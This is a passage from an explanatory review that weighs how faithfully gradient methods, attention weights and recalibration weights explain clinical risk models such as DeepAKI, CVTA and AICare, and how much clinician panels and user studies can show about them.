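| SHAP | 300 hours | 7.8 seconds |
| LIME | 64 hours | 1.7 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | About 41 hours | 1.1 seconds |
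| Chefer | About 3 hours | 0.07 seconds |

Integrated gradients require a gradient calculation for each of 50 steps between the reference and the patient, whereas Chefer requires only one. Fan and colleagues call SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible and advise against both. Their advice is reasonable for a hospital that wants to audit every prediction, but a doctor with one patient could easily wait eight seconds. That doctor has a better reason to avoid SHAP, since integrated gradients outperformed it in seven of nine pairs.

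Fan and colleagues also suggest adding attention layers to recurrent networks to make them easier to interpret, because StageAttn was about as accurate as StageNet. The win table compares explanation methods on the same network, so it can't show that StageAttn is easier to explain. Integrated gradients work on StageNet without any attention, so the main benefit of the extra layer is that it allows a faster method.

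### Raw attention, which the benchmark left out

The benchmark scored neither raw attention weights nor StageNet's recalibration weights. When Fan and colleagues conclude that attention "leveraged properly" explains predictions faithfully, they mean attention multiplied by its gradients. Their results don't support showing the weights alone as an explanation. Scoring raw attention would have been easy, since the Chefer method already stores it. The six methods tested also did not include attention rollout, which PyHealth now includes and describes in its documentation as the standard baseline for gradient-based attention methods.

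*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares raw attention with integrated gradients on predictions of death in MIMIC-III. It reports results for removing or keeping different shares of the record.

| Share of the record | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: integrated gradients | Sufficiency: attention | Sufficiency: integrated gradients |
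|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.118 |
| 20% | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.042 | 0.088 |
| 30% | 0.115 | 0.094 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| 40% | 0.136 | 0.108 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 50% | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so raw attention outperformed integrated gradients in almost every comparison. This is a reason not to assume that gradients always explain a network better than its weights do. FIT and DynaMask had beaten integrated gradients in some of the earlier simulated tests, but here they did much worse than both integrated gradients and raw attention, with overall comprehensiveness of 0.033 and 0.016 respectively.

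However, the result does not carry over to sigmoid recalibration weights. Attention weights add up to a fixed total, so a high one at least means that the network gave that input more weight than others. Sigmoid weights have no fixed total, so they can all be high at once.

### A squeeze-and-excitation network explained with gradients

In *Development and validation of a deep interpretable network*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used integrated gradients, rather than the weights of the squeeze-and-excitation block, to explain their network, DeepAKI. Every six hours, DeepAKI predicts whether an intensive-care patient will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the next 24 hours. The researchers had records of 21,163 patients from a Boston hospital and set aside 3,175 of them for testing.

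For DeepAKI, Yang and colleagues expanded 44 clinical variables into 152 inputs per hour, including recent changes, daily maximums and flags for whether staff had measured a value. A convolution combines the inputs into 64 channels, and three squeeze-and-excitation blocks then weight such combined channels. As in StageNet, the weights don't correspond to biomarkers, so they couldn't serve as a list of risk factors.

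Yang and colleagues say they chose integrated gradients over other explanation methods because it gives finer detail than removing inputs and works with complicated networks. Their other reasons are that DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, assumes the inputs are independent, and that layer-wise relevance propagation restricts the design of the network. They averaged the results over references drawn from the development data to avoid depending on a single reference patient.

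The five most important inputs were:

- urine output over 12 hours, relative to body weight
- the flag for whether staff had measured urine output
- total urine output over 12 hours
- body weight
- the latest change in creatinine

Most of this list is unsurprising, because the definition of acute kidney injury uses a rise in creatinine or a urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. A model that predicts the condition should respond as a patient approaches those limits. Body weight may matter partly because a heavier patient must produce more urine to stay above the urine limit.

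Integrated gradients can also explain how one patient's predicted risk changes over time. A day before a 71-year-old man with chronic kidney disease and diabetes developed kidney injury, DeepAKI predicted a risk of 71.6 per cent. The integrated gradients linked the increase in predicted risk to his falling urine output and to a rise in creatinine from 3.1 to 3.3 milligrams per decilitre. Unlike a recalibration weight, each integrated-gradient value has a sign, so his doctor could see which results raised the predicted risk and which lowered it.

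The measurement flag is the most informative item on the list, but it reflects the hospital's routine rather than the patient's kidney function. Yang and colleagues also tested the model in a Chinese hospital where nurses recorded urine output almost every hour, so the flag carried little information. The model's AUC there was only 0.676, compared with 0.799 in Boston. When they removed all 34 measurement flags and retrained the network, the AUC rose to 0.692 in the Chinese hospital but fell to 0.787 in Boston.

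Here the explanation led to a specific prediction about the model, and retraining supported it. That is better evidence than agreement with medical knowledge, although the improvement was small and the flags explain only a little of the gap between the hospitals. Showing doctors a list of plausible biomarkers without the flag would have hidden the problem.

Yang and colleagues also removed the top five inputs, and the Boston AUC fell to 0.761. They take this as a sign that DeepAKI is robust. The result is weak evidence about the explanation, because they did not compare it with removing five other inputs, and remaining inputs such as creatinine itself carry much of the same information.

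### Setting attention weights to zero

Joshi and Hauskrecht tested CVTA by setting the three largest or smallest attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest. This changed only the attention weights, whereas retraining changes the whole network.

Intervening on a weight in this way can show whether it affects the prediction, which a correlation can't. Suppose a network gives albumin a high weight in very sick patients and also predicts a high risk for them, but the next layer multiplies albumin by zero. Albumin's weight would correlate with the predicted risk without affecting it. Setting the weight to zero would leave the prediction unchanged, which would reveal that the weight has no effect. Any change in the output must come from the altered weights, because the patient's data and the rest of the network stay the same.

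They ran the test on PhysioNet, a set of intensive-care records with 37 variables. The original mean squared error was 0.0023, so the increase of 0.0417 from removing the three largest weights made it about 19 times as large. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase was narrow, from 0.0415 to 0.0420, but the size of the effect varied greatly between variables:

| Variable forecast | Original error | Without the three largest weights | Ratio |
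|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 0.0015 | 0.1996 | 131 |
| Urine output | 0.0003 | 0.0095 | 35 |
| Creatinine | 0.0020 | 0.0091 | 4.5 |
| ALT, a liver enzyme | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 1.4 |
| Troponin I, a marker of heart damage | 0.0638 | 0.0759 | 1.2 |

The test shows that CVTA's forecasts depend on its large attention weights, but the rescaling makes that dependence hard to measure. In one forecast for a patient with high creatinine, the three largest weights were 0.839 on creatinine, 0.039 on troponin T and 0.032 on urine output. Without them, the remaining weights total only 0.09, so rescaling makes each one 11 times as large. The weight on blood urea nitrogen, for example, rises from 0.015 to 0.16. Some of the extra error may therefore come from inflating minor variables rather than losing important ones. Removing the smallest weights involves almost no rescaling, so the two halves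 of the test are not equivalent.

CVTA's attention also explains only part of each forecast:

forecast = last measured value + adjustment from recent values + adjustment from recent trends

For the same patient, the last creatinine was 8.89 milligrams per decilitre and the adjustments were +0.37 and +0.08, which gives a forecast of 9.34. The attention weights concern only the total adjustment of 0.45. The 8.89 is added separately, so setting creatinine's weight to zero would not remove creatinine from the forecast. Albumin can similarly affect AdaCare's prediction through paths that bypass its weight.

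Another problem is that Joshi and Hauskrecht measured error, whereas faithfulness concerns the forecast itself. Suppose the true value is 4, and the model forecasts 5 because it relies on a misleading variable. If removing that variable's weight changes the forecast to 4, the error falls even though the model relied on the variable. Measuring how far each forecast moved would avoid this problem.

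### Unnatural records and conflicting measures

Removal tests can create unnatural records, because something has to replace the removed values. By default, PyHealth's evaluation uses zero. It replaces up to half of the inputs to measure comprehensiveness and between 50 and 99 per cent of them to measure sufficiency. Zero is an average result if the laboratory values are in standard deviations from the average, but in ordinary units it would mean, for example, an albumin of zero, which no living patient has. Even average values can be unrealistic next to the patient's real ones. Retraining without the removed inputs, as Yang and colleagues did with the flags, avoids unnatural records, but the retrained network may use the remaining inputs differently from the original.

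The measures can also disagree when the records are realistic. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This can happen with our dialysis patient, whose predicted risk is 0.40 and whose albumin and C-reactive protein both indicate inflammation. In one explanation, the main reason for the prediction is albumin, and in the other it is diastolic pressure.

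| Explanation | Risk without that biomarker | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only that biomarker | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Diastolic pressure | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Removing albumin hardly changes the predicted risk, because C-reactive protein still indicates the inflammation, so comprehensiveness ranks diastolic pressure above albumin. Sufficiency ranks albumin higher because albumin alone accounts for most of the predicted risk.

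The MIMIC-III comparison above contains an example of this. With the top 10 per cent of the record, integrated gradients had better comprehensiveness than raw attention (0.049 against 0.041) but much worse sufficiency (0.118 against 0.035). Neither method is clearly better in this row, which matters most to doctors because they usually see only the first few items of an explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that two measures of faithfulness can conflict without either being broken, because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model. Evaluators therefore have to choose a meaning and justify it for their setting. The paper applies this argument to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. In our example, a doctor who wonders whether a mistaken albumin result caused the alarm needs comprehensiveness, which shows that it did not. If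 the doctor instead wants to know whether the albumin result would have been enough to raise concern, the right measure is sufficiency. Fan and colleagues multiplied the two measures, which produces a single ranking but leaves open which of these questions the ranking answers.

The choice matters even more for recalibration weights under a third measure, infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues show can conflict with both of the others. It treats the scores as predictions of how much the output will change:

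infidelity = average of (change predicted from the scores − actual change in the output)²

Suppose albumin has a recalibration weight of 0.88, but raising albumin by one standard deviation lowers the risk score by 0.88. If the weight is read as a predicted rise in the risk score, the error is 1.76, or 3.1 when squared. An attribution of −0.88 would have no error. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order of the biomarkers, so weights that rank albumin first could do well on both while being wrong about the direction of its effect.

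## What clinicians said when shown the weights

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity compare an explanation with the model's own output, so researchers can calculate them without asking a doctor. AdaCare's and AICare's designers instead relied on clinicians' opinions and the medical literature to support the models' weights. Clinicians' opinions measure plausibility, which matters for whether a hospital will use a model, but they are poor evidence that the model relied on the biomarkers with the highest weights.

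### The panels for AdaCare and AICare

For AdaCare, Ma and colleagues asked 12 practitioners from the nephrology departments of five hospitals, with 5 to 15 years' experience, how far they agreed with the model's explanations. The paper describes the result only as "highly consistent" with the practitioners' experience. It doesn't include the questions or scores, and refers readers to the project's code repository for details.

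"Highly consistent" could mean an average of 4.5 out of 5 over a hundred patients, or general approval of one chart. The paper also doesn't say whether the practitioners knew what had happened to the patients. Someone who knows that a patient died of peritonitis can easily think of a reason to connect the death to a high weight on albumin.

Ma and colleagues had no test that the explanations could have failed. They took the weights for albumin as confirmation because these matched earlier medical studies. Medicine had not fully explored what the weights suggested about chlorine, and they reported this as a finding that had raised experts' interest. They add that physicians had already begun to use some of the extracted knowledge to help manage kidney failure, so approval by a small panel may have affected patients.

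AICare's first trial is no better documented. According to the preprint, experienced nephrologists were trying out a prototype. In the published article, Ma and colleagues report that the physicians thought AICare could identify at-risk patients early enough for individual treatment, but give neither the number of physicians nor any scores. That view is about the predictions, and a doctor could have formed it from the risk curve without looking at the weights.

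In the same article, Ma and colleagues announced plans for a stricter test, a blinded evaluation by dozens of nephrology practitioners with 7 to 20 years' experience. They had already built an online questionnaire for it, but did not specify what the practitioners would be blinded to. Hiding the source of each ranking would be most useful. If practitioners rated AICare's ranking at 4.2 and a random ranking at 4.0 without knowing which was which, AICare's high score would mean very little.

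### Sixteen clinicians using AICare

In April 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a much more detailed user study of AICare, which did not follow the 2023 plan. The 16 participants included two nurses, two medical students and three obstetricians, and they all knew when they were using AICare.

Each participant assessed ten real patients from their own specialty, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same kind of record. The nephrology participants estimated the risk of death within a year, and the obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth. Both groups chose one of four risk bands and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 50 per cent.

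| Measure | Participants | Without AICare | With AICare | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1–5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Seconds per patient | 12 | 113 | 118 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, one hospital | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, senior staff there | 5 | 56.0% | 80.0% | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, junior staff there | 3 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 0.58 |

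The participants also rated the list of risk factors, which ranks every feature by its weight, 81 out of 100 for usefulness. Their trust in the system averaged 5.18 out of 7 and was highest at the regional hospital (5.54) and lowest among the obstetricians (4.42).

Clinicians became more confident when shown the weights, but the study can't show that they became more accurate. Eight people each assessed five patients per condition, so the rise in accuracy from 62.5 to 72.5 per cent is a difference of four answers out of 40. The model was right about eight of the ten patients, so copying its predictions would have scored 80 per cent. Its published sensitivity and specificity on these patients, 66.7 and 85.7 per cent, fit three deaths and seven survivors, although another table in the paper lists five deaths. If there were three, calling every patient low-risk would have been right 70 per cent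 of the time.

The split by seniority is even less reliable. The paper defines junior clinicians as those with five years' experience or less, but it lists only one such participant at that hospital. The other two counted as junior must have had more experience, and may have been the two nurses.

Zhu and colleagues see the rise in confidence as a benefit, and write that AICare lets clinicians "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy". This could be dangerous for patients, because a doctor who is more confident but no more accurate is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague when the first judgement is wrong. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in their discussion, that junior clinicians may accept the system's output without checking it.

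The study doesn't show that the weights caused any of these effects, because AICare also gave participants a predicted risk, a curve of that risk over time, charts comparing the patient with others, and advice written by a language model. The comparison condition had none of these. To isolate the effect of the weights, a study would need to have some participants use the same interface without them, or with each patient's weights shuffled among the biomarkers. If trust and confidence stayed the same with shuffled weights, they would not depend on whether the weights were right.

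### How clinicians checked the weights

In interviews, participants reacted differently to weights that surprised them. One attending nephrologist usually looked at albumin and potassium, but AICare emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this "opened up my thinking" and would lead her to consult the literature. A chief physician distrusted the system when it gave a high weight to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a patient for whom this contradicted what she knew. A senior nurse suspected that the model overemphasised uric acid.

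These reactions depended on whether the clinician could think of a medical reason for the weight. None of the clinicians could check whether the prediction actually depended on sodium, cystatin C or uric acid. This is especially uncertain for the version they used, because it mixes the biomarkers before weighting them.

Zhu and colleagues found from screen recordings that senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more often than juniors did (2.13 against 0.60 on their measure) and paged further through the list of risk factors (2.04 against 0.93). They call this "adversarial verification" and interpret it as experts testing the model's logic. But pointing at the curve displays the patient's laboratory values, so an expert can confirm that haemoglobin fell, and that a fall is bad for such a patient, without learning whether it affected the predicted risk.

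Another complaint may have been about a faithful weight that looked absurd. A chief physician noticed that the language model had listed digestive disease as a key factor for a patient who had none, and said that a doctor can't trust a conclusion that contradicts common sense. The language model may have invented this, or the prediction model may have given a high weight to the *absence* of digestive disease because that absence lowered the patient's risk. Since the weights have no sign and the instructions to the language model describe them as key factors, the language model could easily present a reassuring fact as a warning. The physician was right to reject the sentence in either case, but the two errors would need different fixes.

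### Attention maps in rehabilitation nursing

Zhao, Hu and Fang (January 2026) asked clinicians to score their model's explanations in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*. The model sorts rehabilitation patients with rare diseases into four risk levels, and the study had records of 2,847 patients with 156 diseases. The model combines vital signs, laboratory results, scans, notes and other data, and its attention weights show how much emphasis it gives to each kind of data in each week.

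Twelve rehabilitation specialists independently rated 100 randomly chosen attention maps on four scales from 1 to 5.

| Scale | Average | Agreement rate | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance | 3.82 | 78.4% | 71.2% |
| Consistency with medical knowledge | 4.01 | 82.6% | 76.8% |
| Actionability | 3.54 | 73.1% | 62.4% |
| Potential to mislead | 2.31 | 81.2% | 23.6% |

Choosing the maps at random is better than showing a few selected patients, and the published scores include unfavourable ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the ratings for relevance and actionability as moderate. They conclude that the maps often highlight sensible features but don't consistently explain enough to change a clinician's reasoning. The reviewers also noticed that some maps emphasised unexpected features without a clear clinical justification.

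Consistency with medical knowledge received the highest score, but it is also the easiest to achieve. In Zhao and colleagues' published example, the map has just four rows: physiological measurements, laboratory results, notes and functional assessments. The weights were higher for physiological measurements early in the patient's rehabilitation, then shifted towards functional assessments and notes. Clinicians found this reasonable. They might have found a map with higher weights for laboratory results in the first week equally reasonable, because all four kinds of data matter for such a patient. Without scores for random maps, we can't tell how much of the 4.01 is due to the model.

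The map most likely to mislead is one that looks right but doesn't describe the model. A specialist can recognise a map that looks strange, but the reviewers had no way to identify a map that only looks right, so they would probably give it a low rating for potential to mislead.

Zhao and colleagues cite the finding from attention research that different weights can give the same prediction. They added the expert review to learn whether the maps were informative or "merely visually plausible", but ratings of how sensible a map looks can't show which. In their discussion, they nevertheless write that clinicians can use the weights to see which data "drove" a risk assessment. They leave a comparison with Shapley values or gradients to future work.

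This study also differs from AdaCare because it concerned softmax weights on whole categories of data. AICare's user study concerned attention weights inside a larger interface. Of these panels, only AdaCare's judged sigmoid recalibration weights on individual biomarkers, and it is the only one without scores.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to move towards it. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and others in which inexperienced clinicians often followed incorrect AI advice despite claiming to be sceptical of it. A reviewer who reads "albumin 54 per cent" may similarly look for reasons to agree, and can always find some in a patient with kidney failure.

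Having clinicians rank the biomarkers before they see the weights would fix this. In AICare's user study, the seven "human-first" participants assessed five patients without AICare and then five *different* patients with it, so nobody recorded an independent opinion and then compared it with the weights for the same patient. The order made almost no difference to trust, which averaged 5.18 in the human-first group and 5.19 in the other.

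Even an independent ranking would agree with many bad explanations, because most biomarkers in these records are there for a good reason. In the 2023 article, Ma and colleagues connect 11 of AICare's 16 biomarkers with at least one cause of death. Suppose a nephrologist accepts any explanation in which at least two of the top three biomarkers are among those 11. There are 560 ways to choose three biomarkers from 16, and 440 of them pass:

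chance of passing = (55 × 5 + 165) / 560 = 79%

Here 55 × 5 is the number of choices with exactly two of the 11, and 165 is the number with three. A computer that picked biomarkers at random would therefore satisfy this nephrologist four times out of five. If the model's explanations passed 85 per cent of the time, the result would sound excellent but would hardly beat chance. One way to correct for this is:

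agreement beyond chance = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.3

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from a random ranking. A stricter nephrologist would approve fewer random rankings, so researchers would have to estimate that expected agreement by showing some to the same people.

Clinicians can even agree more often with the worse explanation when the model has a flaw. Suppose a hospital examines 100 alarms. In 70, the model relied on sensible biomarkers, and in the other 30 it relied mainly on whether staff had ordered a certain test. One explanation method correctly reports what the model relied on in all 100. Another always lists albumin, haemoglobin and blood pressure.

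| Method | Explanations that describe the model | Explanations that clinicians accept |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what the model used | 100 | 70 |
| Always lists familiar biomarkers | At most 70 | 100 |

A panel that scored methods only on agreement would choose the second one, and the hospital would never learn about the 30 bad alarms. DeepAKI had this kind of flaw, since it relied on the flag for urine measurement.

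An odd explanation doesn't show that the model is flawed, either. AICare's weights on the white blood cell count formed no clear pattern. Ma and colleagues suggest that the count may not matter much for predicting death, or that the model may not have learned to use it. A clinician can't tell which is right, but retraining the model without the count would at least show whether it improves predictions.

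### What clinicians can catch

It would still be a mistake to skip clinician review. A programming error that swapped the labels for sodium and potassium might not change the model's accuracy, and removal tests would also miss it because they don't depend on the labels. A nephrologist who saw a "potassium" of 138 with a high weight would notice the error at once. The chief physician who objected to the digestive disease found a similarly obvious fault.

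Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, which usually leaves researchers nothing to follow up. When an experienced doctor rejects an explanation, something is probably wrong with the model, the explanation, the data or the doctor's own knowledge, and researchers can investigate which. Zhao and colleagues could have started with the unexpected features in the rehabilitation maps, removing those inputs and checking whether the predicted risk changed.

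Agreement also affects whether clinicians use the system. Zhu and colleagues report that clinicians in early interviews rejected models that gave only a risk score, and that participants quickly lost trust when a weight made no medical sense. A faithful explanation has no effect on care if doctors ignore it. Doctors may also give up on a system for reasons unrelated to its explanations, such as crowded charts, and Zhu and colleagues report a usability score of 64 out of 100 for AICare.

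The need for doctors' acceptance is a reason to give them explanations they can understand, but it doesn't justify unfaithful ones. If doctors reject a faithful explanation because the model relies on something silly, the hospital should fix the model.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

A better question for a panel is whether an explanation helps people recognise when the model is wrong. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured this with 180 people from a university's psychology participant pool, none of whom had a background in computer vision. The model identified bird species from images.

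Akula and Zhu divided the participants at random into nine groups. One group saw only the images and the model's answers. Five groups also saw heat maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered most. The other three saw explanations of different kinds: one based on concepts such as "striped", one that identified features whose presence or absence supported the answer, and one that showed what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Afterwards, participants had to predict which images the model would get right. The study scored them on two measures:

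positive trust = share of the model's correct answers that the participant expected to be correct

negative trust = share of the model's wrong answers that the participant expected to be wrong

Suppose the model is right about 80 images and wrong about 20. Someone who always believes it scores 100 per cent on the first measure (correct answers anticipated) and 0 on the second (errors anticipated). Someone who anticipates 72 of the correct answers and 15 of the errors scores 90 and 75 per cent, and is much better prepared to use the model. The first person might well score higher, though, if both were asked whether they agree with the explanation.

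The groups with heat maps did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on either measure. The groups that saw concepts or changed images did significantly better than the heat-map groups. In a further test, participants compared three networks of different quality, and heat maps again gave no advantage over no explanation. Participants rated the usefulness of heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

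The title claims more than the experiment can support. The heat maps came from methods such as LIME and smoothed gradients, and none showed a network's attention weights. Groups averaged 20 people, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more and could have missed a modest benefit. Akula and Zhu also describe the trust results without giving the scores. The findings may not apply to clinicians, because a nephrologist knows far more about laboratory values than a psychology student knows about highlighted bird images.

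Akula and Zhu chose the task for their experiment because earlier studies had led them to believe that such maps reflect what affects the network's output in that task. If they were right, even a faithful explanation may not help people judge a model. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from earlier research. They say feature importance often fails to improve decisions because it gives users more to think about without making errors easier to detect.

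AICare's user study could have tested this on clinicians. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong, but their accuracy figures combine these patients with those for whom it was right. Separate figures would show whether participants followed the wrong predictions. The model was wrong for only two of the ten patients used to measure accuracy, though, so a useful answer would need a much larger study.

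A planned AICare feature would let clinicians change a laboratory value and see how the predicted risk changes, which is closer to the explanations that worked in the bird experiment. For our dialysis patient, a doctor could raise albumin from 33.8 to 38 and see whether the predicted risk falls from 40 per cent to 25 or stays the same. This would directly test the model's dependence on albumin, but a doctor who sees the risk fall might be tempted to treat the albumin value itself.
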